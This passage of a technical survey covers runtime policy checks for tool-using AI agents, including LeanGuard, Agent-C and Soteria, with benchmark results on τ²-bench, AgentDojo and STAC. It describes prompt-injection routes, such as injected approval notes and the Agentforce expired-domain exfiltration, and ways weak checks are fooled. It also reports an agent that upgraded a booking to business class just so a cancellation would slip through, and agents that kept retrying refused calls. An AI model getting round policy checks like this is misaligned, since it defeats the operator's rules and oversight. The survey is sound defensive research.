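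The permission system and the gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy evaluation. ActPlane, a product that enforces rules in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions and stopped one of them. It missed all seven tool calls because its installed components did not intercept them. The table's kernel row of 13 paths, or 14 if the setup allows, is therefore an upper limit, and a particular product may cover far fewer. ActPlane and a harness check would together have checked 14 of the workload's 15 actions, although the team did not run that combination.

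Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining checks above the kernel adds detail but no coverage. This holds for the five paths that none of those designs checks, but it is too strong in general. Their table lists two paths that a gateway may check, depending on its setup, but marks both as bypassed when the operator adds the same gateway to a permission system.

"Checked" also says nothing about the quality of the decision. An action that a badly written rule waves through counts as checked.

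A developer can apply the method without the software by listing every way the agent can change something and the check that each one goes through. The list is short for the airline agent in τ²-bench because the agent can only call its 14 tools, and the harness dispatches every call. A coding agent that can run arbitrary programs needs both a check in the harness to evaluate what an action means and operating system restrictions to limit what those programs can access.

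### Evidence a check may trust

The model writes the arguments of a tool call, so a check has to treat them as a proposal. The check can base its decision on two sources, the authoritative database and the monitoring software's log of events it handled itself. A claim that the customer agreed is not evidence of agreement, whether it comes from the agent, an email or a web page.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a system that checks calls in the harness. Before each decision, the system takes a snapshot of the database and reads its own journal of earlier calls. It never treats text inside a tool's output as evidence, so an injected note that the customer has approved a payment does not count as approval.

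The same principle applies to amounts. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, gives the example of an email that asks an agent to wire someone their balance. The model must extract a figure from the text, since ordinary code can't interpret a free-form request. The check then compares that figure with the balance in the company's accounts.

An approval needs more care because it begins as something a person says. In Sankar and colleagues' design, the software builds a proposal containing the exact action, its arguments, the affected record, the state of the database and the details shown to the customer. A confirmation counts only if it matches all of these, and it can be used only once. This works well if the customer presses a button on a screen that the agent cannot operate. If the customer types "yes, but no more than 50" into a chat, something has to interpret the sentence, and the proofs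 do not cover that step. In the experiments, a language model replaced the confirmation screen and sometimes produced faulty records, including one approval that left out the customer's payment limit.

Even a genuine log or database can contain text that outsiders wrote. A reservation's creation time comes from the booking system, but the customer may have written the note beside it. A check that trusts both equally can reach the wrong result, so the developer has to decide which fields to trust. Kekatos and colleagues found this weakness when they replayed recorded benchmark runs against a rule that allowed payments only to known recipients. The rule accepted a recipient as known if the name appeared in the right format earlier in the trace, and other people could write to parts of the trace.

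Kekatos and colleagues repaired the rule by tying each fact to its authoritative lookup, so it now accepts a recipient only from the account system's answer to a query the agent actually issued. This removed the deception in every case they tested, without changing how many attacks the rule caught or how many harmless runs it interrupted. The weak and repaired rules gave identical verdicts on clean data, so a developer would need an adversarial test to tell which one was in place. The repair cannot help if the account system itself holds false data. They also suggest accepting only recipients who were on file before the session began and requiring explicit confirmation for new ones, but the recorded runs lacked the data to test either idea.

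One proposal is to log twelve fields for every event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number, a session number, the state before, the state after, and a label for how much the operator trusts the source. The harness has all of this when the call is made, so recording it takes little extra work. Rules about approvals and time windows cannot work without the approval number and the time.

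The order of entries in a log doesn't always show what influenced an action, especially when several agents and tools run at once. FORGE, the system built by Palumbo and colleagues, therefore records dependencies. If an agent received a document before it proposed an email, FORGE records that the email may depend on the document and on everything the document depends on. A rule can then block any email to an outside address that depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. Because FORGE records possible influence, the rule will presumably also block some emails that contain nothing from the confidential file.

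### Facts that go stale

Information an agent has looked up can become outdated before the agent acts on it. Barke and Murali describe a calendar agent that looks up when a user is free, continues a long conversation and then books a meeting. They recommend checking availability again just before the booking, because the earlier result may no longer be accurate.

Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Vulnerabilities in LLM-Enabled Agents*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that require at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. In the Slack tasks, with GPT-4o, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the two calls, most of it while the model interpreted the first result. Merging both calls into one tool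 cut the gap to 0.07 seconds.

There is little evidence on how often such gaps cause harm. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* places only two papers in this category. One is Lilienthal and Hong's, and the other is a study of ten open-source browser agents in which web pages could change between the agent's plan and its click.

A runtime assertion that rereads the database immediately before the call avoids most of the delay, because it doesn't depend on what the agent read earlier. A short gap remains between the assertion's read and the tool's write. A developer can close it with a revision number that increases whenever a record changes:

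1. The check reads reservation JK9O19 at revision 7 and finds it eligible.
2. An airline employee records that the customer has boarded the first flight, which raises the revision to 8.
3. The tool asks the database to cancel the reservation only if its revision is still 7.
4. The database refuses, and the harness runs the check again on the new record.

If the check is inside the tool, the database can achieve the same effect by performing the read and the write as one transaction. A revision number on one record doesn't cover facts stored elsewhere, such as flight status. Sankar and colleagues compute theirs as a digest, a short fingerprint, of all the stored data the decision depends on. The digest doesn't change just because time passes, so either the write has to repeat the 24-hour test or the airline has to decide that the test uses the time of the customer's request.

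Approvals can also become outdated. In one of Sankar and colleagues' policies, a confirmation for a sensitive action expires after ten minutes, or sooner if the relevant data changes.

Lists of trusted destinations go stale more slowly and less noticeably. In September 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, that could let an agent send customer data to an outside server. According to O'Reilly, the server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, but its registration had expired, and the researchers registered it for about five dollars. The destination check worked as written, but the list didn't reflect the domain's change of ownership. If every entry had an assigned owner and an expiry date, someone would have to confirm it periodically or it would drop off the list.

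### Reserving an action before it runs

A check can also go wrong because another action is still in progress. Suppose the limit is 1,000 a day to one recipient, and an agent proposes two transfers of 600 to Ana at almost the same time. The table compares two kinds of software. One counts a transfer when it finishes, and the other reserves the amount before the transfer starts.

| Event | Counting finished transfers | Reserving first |
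|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes transfer A | Total is 0: allow | Total is 0: allow, and raise it to 600 |
| The agent proposes transfer B while A is running | Total is still 0: allow | Total is 600: refuse |
| All permitted transfers finish | Ana has received 1,200 | Ana has received 600 |

The software has to test the total and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, or two checks could both read a total of 0 before either raises it.

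Reservations also prevent accidental repeats. If a refund request times out, the agent has no confirmation that the customer received the money and may try again. Sankar and colleagues' software records a reservation before it runs the tool and later marks the outcome as successful, failed or unknown. The reservation immediately blocks further attempts at an action that may happen only once. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and its amount still counts against any spending limit.

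The drawback is that a refund that did fail stays blocked until someone discovers the failure. An operator can shorten the wait with a program that checks the original request's status with the payment service and releases the reservation if no money moved.

### How long a check takes

Comparing a few values takes very little time. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a policy check for agents on a personal computer that took about 0.2 milliseconds on average and 0.745 milliseconds at most. The evaluation lists only nine test calls, too few to reveal much about rare delays. AgentSpec's one to three milliseconds, reported earlier, are in the same range. According to *AgentWall*, the tools themselves typically take tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

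Such timing figures usually leave out the slow steps. *Bounded Agents* (2026) times a check over 20,000 repetitions but states that the measurement excludes network round trips, fetching the policy from another machine, writing the log and running any model. A check that reads the authoritative database often needs at least one of these.

Differences in delay add up because one session can contain dozens to hundreds of tool calls, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Over 200 calls, a check that takes 0.2 milliseconds adds 0.04 seconds in total. If each check also waits 50 milliseconds for a remote database, the total rises to about 10 seconds. A model that takes one second to judge each call would add more than three minutes.

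Storing earlier decisions saves time but brings back the problem of stale facts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the software must discard a stored decision whenever the agent's delegated authority, the tool's definition or the context changes. The airline could safely store the decision that its agent may use the cancellation tool at all, since that rarely changes. It should not store the decision that JK9O19 is eligible, because that eligibility expires at 18:00.

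The same paper proposes a fast route for familiar, verified calls and a slow route for new or riskier ones, which would get a full evaluation and perhaps need a person's approval. It treats the rules for choosing a route as an unsolved problem, because an attacker would try to make a risky call look familiar. It also warns against switching checks off for calls that seem unimportant.

### When the check itself fails

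A check can time out, crash or lack a fact it needs. The check is fail-open if the software then allows the action and fail-closed if the software refuses it. Developers sometimes make this choice without noticing.

Suppose the airline's flight-data service goes down for half an hour. The earlier Python cancellation check queries that service to find out whether the customer has flown any part of the trip and whether the airline has cancelled a flight. If the service's connector returns an empty value when it gets no response, Python treats it as "no" in both tests. The table compares this with a check that refuses the cancellation whenever a fact is missing.

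| Reservation | Correct result | Missing fact counts as "no" | Missing fact means refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business class, first flight already flown | Reject | Allow | Reject |
| Economy, booked last week, uninsured, flight cancelled by the airline | Allow | Reject | Reject |
| JK9O19 at 15:00, not yet flown | Allow | Allow | Reject |

With empty values, the same outage makes one condition fail open and another fail closed. The business-class customer gets a cancellation that the policy forbids, and no error appears.

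FORGE's rule language treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so the wording of a rule determines whether a missing fact allows or blocks a call, as with NOMOS's "block while" and "block until" rules. If no rule allows or forbids an action, the operator's default applies. Sankar and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by treating an error as different from "no" and allowing a call only if every relevant condition evaluates without an error.

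Refusing on every error can block legitimate actions. In Sankar and colleagues' tests on τ²-bench, the software stopped 1,702 calls, but for 72 of them, or about 4%, it could identify no broken rule. The component that prepares facts for the check had failed on the precision of certain prices. In the airline's outage, a fail-closed check refuses two customers who are entitled to cancel, and one of them could lose that right if the service stays down past the 24-hour limit. The harness can protect this customer by recording when the request arrived and passing the case to an employee.

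*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes that when a check exceeds its time limit, the software should respond according to the risk of the action. It blocks a high-risk action and opens an urgent case for review. It may allow a lower-risk action, but must log the action and alert someone. After repeated failures, a "circuit breaker" puts the whole system into a restricted mode. For the airline, this could mean that the agent still answers questions but leaves all changes to staff.

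This division seems sensible if "lower-risk" means easy to reverse. An employee can correct an extra bag the next morning, but may not be able to restore a cancelled seat that the airline has since sold, or retrieve personal data from a stranger's inbox. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to overload the check, so it suits failures that an outsider cannot cause.

A check that never started is harder to notice than one that crashes, because it produces no errors. ActPlane's kernel programs loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so a routine system update could leave an agent without its check. Before each measurement, their software attempted an action forbidden by the policy, and it started measuring only after the check had refused the action and the refusal had appeared in the log. The airline could run the same test after every update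 by trying to cancel an ineligible dummy reservation.

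## Responding when an assertion fails

When a check rejects a cancellation, the customer is still waiting, and the agent chooses its next step based on the response the software returns. That response therefore affects both whether the customer gets help and whether the airline follows its policy.

### Six ways to respond

| Response | Airline example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The session ends and an employee takes over | The tools or the data have become unreliable, or the agent seems to be following an attacker |
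| Refuse the call | The harness reports only that it did not run the cancellation | The reason would reveal private data or help an attacker |
| Refuse with a reason | The harness adds that the booking is 25 hours old and has no other ground for cancellation | The agent can correct the call, complete a missing step or explain the refusal to the customer |
| Ask a person | The customer confirms the cancellation on a separate screen | The rule requires someone's consent or judgement |
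| Substitute a permitted call | The harness charges a flight change to the customer's card instead of a travel certificate | One permitted call clearly serves the same purpose |
| Undo the change | The software restores a second reservation that a faulty tool cancelled by mistake | A postcondition failed and the change is reversible |

AgentSpec's four responses are versions of stopping, asking, substituting and refusing with a reason.

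Undoing is the least dependable of the six responses. If the tool writes to a database that the developer controls, the software can run the call inside a transaction, test the postcondition and save the change only if it holds. Once the change is saved, reversing it takes a compensating action, such as rebooking the seat, which isn't always possible. The compensating action is also a write, so it should pass the same assertions.

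*Soteria* aborts the run when a tool's result violates its postcondition. It verifies plans on the assumption that every tool behaves as its contract describes, so a failed postcondition means the verification no longer holds. Aborting doesn't reverse any change the tool has already made, so an operator needs a separate procedure to undo it.

How often each response fits depends on why calls fail. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 refusals that their system, LeanGuard, issued to agents in τ²-bench:

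| What would have put the call right | Refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own list | 534 | 33% |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | 18% |
| Different argument values | 252 | 16% |
| The customer's approval | 185 | 11% |
| Nothing, because the agent had already done the action | 191 | 12% |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 | 9% |

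Almost all of the 534 calls in the first row came from telecom agents that tried to operate tools on the customer's phone. The reason given for the refusal could tell the agent to ask the customer to operate them instead. Only about one refusal in nine called for a person's approval. In about a fifth of cases, no correction existed, so the agent had to explain the refusal or move on. These agents ran on small models, and stronger models would probably produce a different mix.

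### What LeanGuard checks and what its proof covers

LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks. A policy contains three kinds of rule. A permit places an action in an authorised class, and LeanGuard refuses any action without one. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold. A forbid blocks an action outright. Let c be everything the check can read about a proposed call: the call itself, the facts from the database and the history of the run. Then

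allow(c) ⇔ at least one permit holds in c, and every applicable requirement holds in c, and no applicable forbid holds in c, and no relevant rule produced an error.

For the airline, the permit covers the agent's 14 tools. The requirements for a cancellation include that the customer owns the reservation, the agent has looked it up, there is a ground for cancelling, and the customer has confirmed this exact cancellation. For reservation JK9O19 at 19:00, every requirement is met except the ground for cancelling, so LeanGuard blocks the cancellation. A permit cannot override a failed requirement, however broad the permit is. The three τ²-bench policies contain no forbids because Sankar and colleagues wrote every prohibition as a requirement. Together, the policies have 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean.

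Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their rule language in temporal logic, separately from the program that evaluates the rules. They then proved that for every policy and every history, the program's answer matches that definition. Lean checks the proof once, when someone builds the policy, so the proof adds no delay to individual calls.

Any call LeanGuard allows therefore satisfies the formal policy. The stronger claim, that the agent cannot cause a change the policy forbids, also requires the component that reads the database to report its contents accurately and every consequential call to pass through LeanGuard.

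The proof does not show whether the rules match the airline's intentions. A language model drafted the rules, and people corrected them by hand. If someone had typed 42 hours instead of 24, the proof would still succeed, and LeanGuard would reliably enforce a 42-hour limit.

### Bare refusals and refusals with reasons

The test used 278 τ²-bench tasks and five of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted each task once under each of three conditions. In the first, the model called tools directly. In the second, LeanGuard blocked forbidden calls and reported only that they had not run. In the third, LeanGuard also listed the failed rules with the evidence and gave a plain-language hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The proof does not cover the wording of the hints.

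| | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | – | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions the agent recovered | – | 34 | 48 |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher, because replaying a recorded run cannot show whether the customer had consented. LeanGuard runs only calls that pass, so the zeros follow from its design. They confirm that the software worked but not that the rules were complete. A judge model that read the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of runs in the third arm, down from 9.7% without a guard. Some of these flags were mistakes, and others were for conduct that no rule covered, such as transferring a customer to an employee too early.

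A refused action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. Giving reasons for refusals raised the recovery rate from 5.5% to 9.1% of refused actions (p = 0.02). About three quarters of recovered actions were in tasks that the agent went on to solve. In runs with a refusal but no recovery, agents solved only about 35% of tasks. Some refused requests had no permitted solution, which probably explains part of this gap.

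The evidence that giving reasons improves task success is weaker. Compared with no guard, bare refusals lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Refusals with reasons lowered it by 1.8 points, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.21), as could the difference between the two kinds of refusal (p = 0.13).

The average also obscures a drop in retail success from 73.9% to 66.0% with reasons. Success rose by about 2.5 points in each of the other two settings. In a separate test with four runs per task, Qwen3.5-4B's retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One retail rule, which lets the agent modify each order only once, is stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls in the main test. This rule may explain some of the loss, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

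Four of the five models scored 2.2 to 5.8 points higher with reasons than with bare refusals. The largest model's score fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Reasons can't have caused most of that drop, because in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare refusals, it received no refusals in the run with reasons. Those runs differed because the simulated customer said something different. This randomness may also account for part of the other models' gains.

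### Finding a permitted substitute

When only an argument is wrong, software can search for a call that the policy allows. Sankar and colleagues define a repair of the arguments x as an alternative x′ from a finite list of candidates C that meets two conditions:

x′ ∈ C, with EditOK(x, x′) and allow(c with x′ in place of x).

In EditOK, the developer states which changes preserve the user's intention. Suppose an account has a limit of 100 units and has already spent 60. If the agent proposes to spend 70, the total would be 130, so LeanGuard refuses. If the candidate amounts are 60, 50, 40 and 30, the search tries them in that order. The first two would bring the total to 120 and 110, which are over the limit. The third would bring it to 100, so the search stops and returns 40 with a proof that the policy allows it.

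The proof doesn't show that the user wants to spend 40. A smaller donation may be welcome, but paying 40 towards a bill of 70 leaves the bill unpaid. A person has to write EditOK so that it distinguishes these cases.

The search repaired 88 of the 252 refusals caused by argument values (35%), in a median of 2 milliseconds. It repaired 64 of these by sending a refund to the order's original payment method, and 18 by charging a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The rules in these cases permit few choices, so the right edit is easy to list in advance. The search had no candidates to try for 47 of the 252 refusals.

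The search ran on recorded refusals after the test, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs were useful, although the agents may have found the right call more often in easier tasks.

A developer who uses such a search can execute the repair immediately or return it to the agent as a suggestion. A suggestion is safer when the customer has to agree to the change. For example, a customer who asked for a refund to a gift card should know that the money will go to a credit card instead. In LeanGuard, a confirmation covers only the exact arguments that were confirmed, so the changed call would need a new confirmation.

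Ray proves that a gate that can substitute calls can't enforce more rules than one that can only refuse them. The only benefit of substitution is that it may let the agent complete a task that would have failed after a refusal. The guarantee holds only if the substitute call itself obeys the rule at that point in the run.

### A deployment that withheld approvals

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard with reasons on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Direct attacks put the malicious instruction in the request itself, and indirect attacks hide it in material the agent reads. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. The success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

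Most of that loss comes from how the team set up the test. The agent had permission to read the customer's own records and public data but not to write, and nobody was available to approve a write. It couldn't complete a booking, a trade or a case note, so success on harmless tasks fell to zero in travel, finance and law. Telecom tasks rarely need a write, so success on harmless tasks stayed at 75%, while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

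In all, agents solved 1,918 harmless cases without a guard and failed them with one. In 992 of these, LeanGuard's first intervention was to refuse to register a medical patient. In another 810, it first refused a different write that lacked permission or approval. In 103, its first intervention came from a check that failed closed, and in the remaining 13 it never intervened.

The setup also makes the protection look better than it would be in normal use. Software that blocks every write also blocks an attacker's writes, but a working travel agency would have to allow some bookings, and an attack might then get one approved. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything. The harm came from what the agent told the user, such as a false bill amount.

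### Rejecting a call while the model writes it

Software can also intervene before the agent has a finished call to propose. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, does this while the model is generating text:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, and the software checks that each argument has the right type.
2. When the call is complete, a solver determines whether the run could still satisfy all the rules if this call went ahead.
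3. If it could, the harness runs the call. If not, the software deletes the call from the model's output, and the model generates again from that point.
4. After a fixed number of attempts, the software gives the model an error message instead.

As with DSPy's retries, a deleted draft call has no external effects. The model doesn't see the deleted call, so it has no refusal to react to until the error message arrives.

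Step 3 requires the probabilities with which the model chooses each word, and commercial providers don't supply all of them. For Claude and GPT models, Agent-C therefore discards the whole reply and sends the prompt again. The researchers ran Claude at temperature zero, which makes replies nearly repeatable, so resending the same prompt would often have produced the same forbidden call. When a retry avoided that call, the error message may have been much of the reason.

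The next table gives results on the original τ-bench. A completed task counts only if the agent broke no rule.

| Model and setting | Runs that obeyed the policy, unguarded | Tasks completed, unguarded | Tasks completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
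| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every run obeyed the policy. The gains in completed tasks are large for the open model and small for the two commercial ones, which already broke fewer rules. In the airline setting with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec scored 38.7%, slightly better than Agent-C. The original airline tasks contain known errors, which probably lower all the airline scores.

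For each setting, the team also wrote 17 adversarial tasks in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 29% of the harmful retail goals without a guard and none with Agent-C.

Deleting part of a reply wastes fewer tokens (pieces of words) than starting again. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, Agent-C discarded an average of 18 tokens per run when it could backtrack and 257 when it had to resend the prompt. Task completion was also higher with backtracking, at 42.1% compared with 36.5%. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C lengthened the average benign task from 333 to 480 seconds.

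### Verifying a plan before the run

Agent-C checks one call at a time, so an agent can still reach a point where no permitted call completes the task. *Soteria* has the model write a plan and verifies it before any tool runs. The plan is a flowchart of tool calls, with branches that depend on their results.

Suppose the model plans to look up a reservation, calculate its age, and cancel it if it is at most 24 hours old. An automated program verifier called Dafny follows every path through the flowchart and keeps track of what must be true at each step. It tests three things:

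- Each tool's precondition follows from what is known when the plan calls it.
- The plan never gets stuck. If its branches covered bookings younger than 24 hours and older than 24 hours, a booking exactly 24 hours old would have nowhere to go.
- Every complete path obeys the policy.

This plan fails the third test because one path cancels the reservation without checking whether the customer has already flown. The verifier reports which rule failed, and the model can revise the plan up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules that remain unproved.

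An agent can depart from a verified plan and break the rules, so a monitor checks every call against them during the run. When the monitor refuses a call, the agent sees the reason and the remaining steps of the plan, which it can then follow. A stricter mode permits only the calls in the plan, but it would also block harmless ones, such as looking up a second reservation that the customer asks about.

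The evaluation covered τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long, multi-step work with files and other tools. Agents using Soteria broke none of its formal rules with any of four models. The table shows the share of tasks completed without a violation for Soteria and for the best of four alternatives: an unguarded agent, NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts.

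| Model | Airline: best alternative, Soteria | Retail: best alternative, Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0%, 60.0% | 20.2%, 35.1% | 2.3%, 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0%, 62.0% | 38.6%, 45.6% | 2.3%, 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0%, 70.0% | 31.6%, 56.1% | 4.7%, 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0%, 88.0% | 46.5%, 90.4% | 11.6%, 18.6% |

Part of this advantage comes from the evaluation's scoring rule, under which a completed task with one violation scores zero. If violations are ignored, the unguarded Opus agent completed 30.2% of tasks on Toolathlon, more than Soteria's 18.6%. Many of those violations were failures to read a file before or after writing it.

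Adding the system's parts one at a time in the airline setting shows how much each contributes. With Gemini 3 Flash, verified plans without the monitor still led to 22 violations, and the success rate was 38%. Adding the monitor raised the success rate to 62%. The share of tasks completed, with or without violations, was 62% in both versions, so the monitor made the completed tasks compliant but did not increase their number.

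In retail, Opus without a guard often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to an employee instead of making the change. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, but in all of them when it had a plan. An agent that transfers customers too readily breaks few rules, so assertions alone would not have exposed this problem.

Most of the results come from a single run per task. When the team repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also makes airline tasks more expensive because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 unguarded. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria cut their cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

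### Agents that repeat a refused call

In Sankar and colleagues' τ²-bench test, when LeanGuard refused a call without giving a reason, agents repeated the same call 30% of the time, and LeanGuard refused it again. Giving a reason reduced this to 22%. The smallest model didn't improve, perhaps because it could not use the explanation.

Telling an agent why a call was blocked doesn't help if the agent has no way to fix the problem. After LeanGuard blocked agents from registering patients in DTap's medical tasks, the agents kept calling tools for patients who did not exist. LeanGuard stopped 36,511 calls in the harmless medical runs, or roughly 10 to 14 per run (calculated). The agents had no permission to register anyone, so it would have been better to end each run at the first refusal and pass the case to an employee.

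A developer can keep an agent from repeatedly retrying a refused call by counting refusals. When the same call fails twice for the same reason, the harness can block further attempts and transfer the case. An agent could avoid that limit by changing one argument each time, so the run also needs a cap on total refusals. The count for a call should restart when the relevant facts change. Otherwise, an agent that obtains a missing confirmation could have no attempts left.

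### Approval requests that tire people

Sending every blocked call to a person would avoid many wrong refusals, but it could produce more requests than anyone can read carefully. In the τ²-bench arm with reasons, LeanGuard blocked 73 calls in 278 conversations with the largest model and 383 calls in the same number of conversations with the smallest. At those rates, 1,000 conversations would produce about 260 requests with the largest model and 1,380 with the smallest. If each request took a minute to review, an employee would need more than four hours for the largest model and 23 hours for the smallest.

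Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests may start approving requests without reading them, and so miss a dangerous one. This problem is called approval fatigue. LeanGuard's results can't show how serious it is, because language models, which don't get tired, simulated both the customer and the confirmation screen.

The developer can at least avoid unnecessary requests. Since only 11% of the refusals needed approval, asking about every one would have produced nearly nine times as many requests as the policy required. Code should also test eligibility before anyone asks for consent, so that customers don't confirm a cancellation the airline will refuse. If a customer wants three changes, one screen can list all three with their exact details. A general permission to "make the necessary changes" would also reduce the number of requests, but the customer would be approving changes they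 had never seen.

As with AgentSpec's `user_inspection`, a request for an exception to the fare rules has to go to an employee, not to the customer.

### What the agent tries after a refusal

A refusal can lead an agent to another violation. In one unguarded run that *Soteria* describes, a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class and then cancelled it, because business class is an accepted ground for cancellation. *Soteria* calls this a workaround the policy does not permit, although the benchmark gave the run full credit. A refusal that lists the accepted grounds could suggest the same workaround to an agent that hadn't thought of it.

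Ray proves that recordings of unguarded runs cannot show how an agent will react to a refusal. The proof uses two systems that behave identically until a gate blocks an action. For example, two airline agents might both cancel an ineligible reservation when nothing stops them, so their logs are the same. After a refusal, one explains the policy to the customer and finishes, while the other proposes a new violation and so needs more interventions to stay safe.

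This also changes when a fallible judge should block. Let p be the probability that the proposed call is a violation, λ the cost of a violation and w the cost of blocking a permitted call. Let Γ be the expected future cost after blocking minus the expected future cost after allowing. In Ray's model, the best decision is to block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

With λ = 10, w = 1 and p = 0.2, the left side is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If blocking has no effect on later behaviour, then Γ = 0 and the gate should block. If a refusal tends to start a series of risky retries and Γ = 2, allowing the call is the better choice. A rule that tolerates no violations does not allow this trade-off, so the developer has to reduce the harm that follows a refusal instead, for example by handing the case to an employee.

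Ray's experiments with live agents suggest that the effect can be large. In 389 matched pairs of runs, the 7-billion-parameter judge prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of both numbers, and the difference between them could be chance.

The gate can make better decisions if it takes its earlier ones into account. Ray calculated the best possible gates for a small mathematical model in which an agent may retry after a refusal, with a 5% limit on the risk of a violation. The expected cost was 0.551 for a gate that remembered the whole run, 0.863 for one that used only the current risk score and the step number, and 1.137 for one with a single fixed threshold. The model is invented, so these numbers don't predict the improvement for a real agent.

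The airline could apply the idea by logging refusals as events that later assertions can read:

cancel(r) → not once (cabin_change(r) and once refused(cancel(r)))

This condition fails if the agent changes a reservation's cabin after a refused cancellation and then tries to cancel again. The harness can then ask an employee whether to allow the cancellation. A customer who upgraded for another reason would have to wait for that decision.

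## Testing whether assertions work and what they cost

An assertion that runs without errors can still block the wrong calls, and one that blocks the right calls can still leave customers without help. A developer therefore has to measure how many violations the assertions stop and how much legitimate work they disturb. Two measures cover much of this:

precision of an assertion = blocks that stopped a real violation / all of its blocks

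benign firing rate = harmless runs in which at least one assertion fires / all harmless runs

As with guardrails, precision falls when violations are rare, so a benchmark full of attacks makes an assertion look more precise than it will be in ordinary use. The benign firing rate doesn't depend on how common violations are, but adding assertions can only raise it.

A thorough test has five steps:

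1. Replay recorded runs and see which ones the assertions would have flagged.
2. Switch the assertions on for live traffic, but only to record.
3. Run the agent on the same tasks with and without blocking.
4. Examine the blocks of each assertion separately.
5. Repeat the test on tasks that nobody used while writing the rules, and again whenever the model changes.

The first two steps are cheap and can't disrupt anyone's work. Only the third shows what blocking does to the agent's results.

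### Replaying recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on recorded runs. Each rule forbids one kind of risky action unless an approval came earlier. The five kinds are deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a setting or operating a device. The runs came from AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, and from STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks. Each attack is a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually, followed by a harmful last step.

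| Recorded runs | Number | Share in which a rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack succeeded | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC, on the harmful last step | 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 123 | 29.3% |

The assertions' firing rate on harmless runs has a wide 95% interval, from 22% to 38%, because there were only 123 such runs. STAC contains no harmless runs, so its 71.8% firing rate can't be compared with a false-alarm rate on the same dataset. Three existing log-checking programs flagged the same 347 STAC chains as the team's own script. This agreement shows that the software evaluated the rules correctly, but not that the rules are good.

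The results differ greatly between AgentDojo's four settings:

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The banking figures result from the lack of approvals in AgentDojo's recorded runs. The payment rule requires an earlier approval for any payment, so in these runs it amounts to "never make a payment". Banking assistants routinely make payments for their users, so the rule fires on those payments as well as the attacker's. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky words in tool names would have given the same verdicts.

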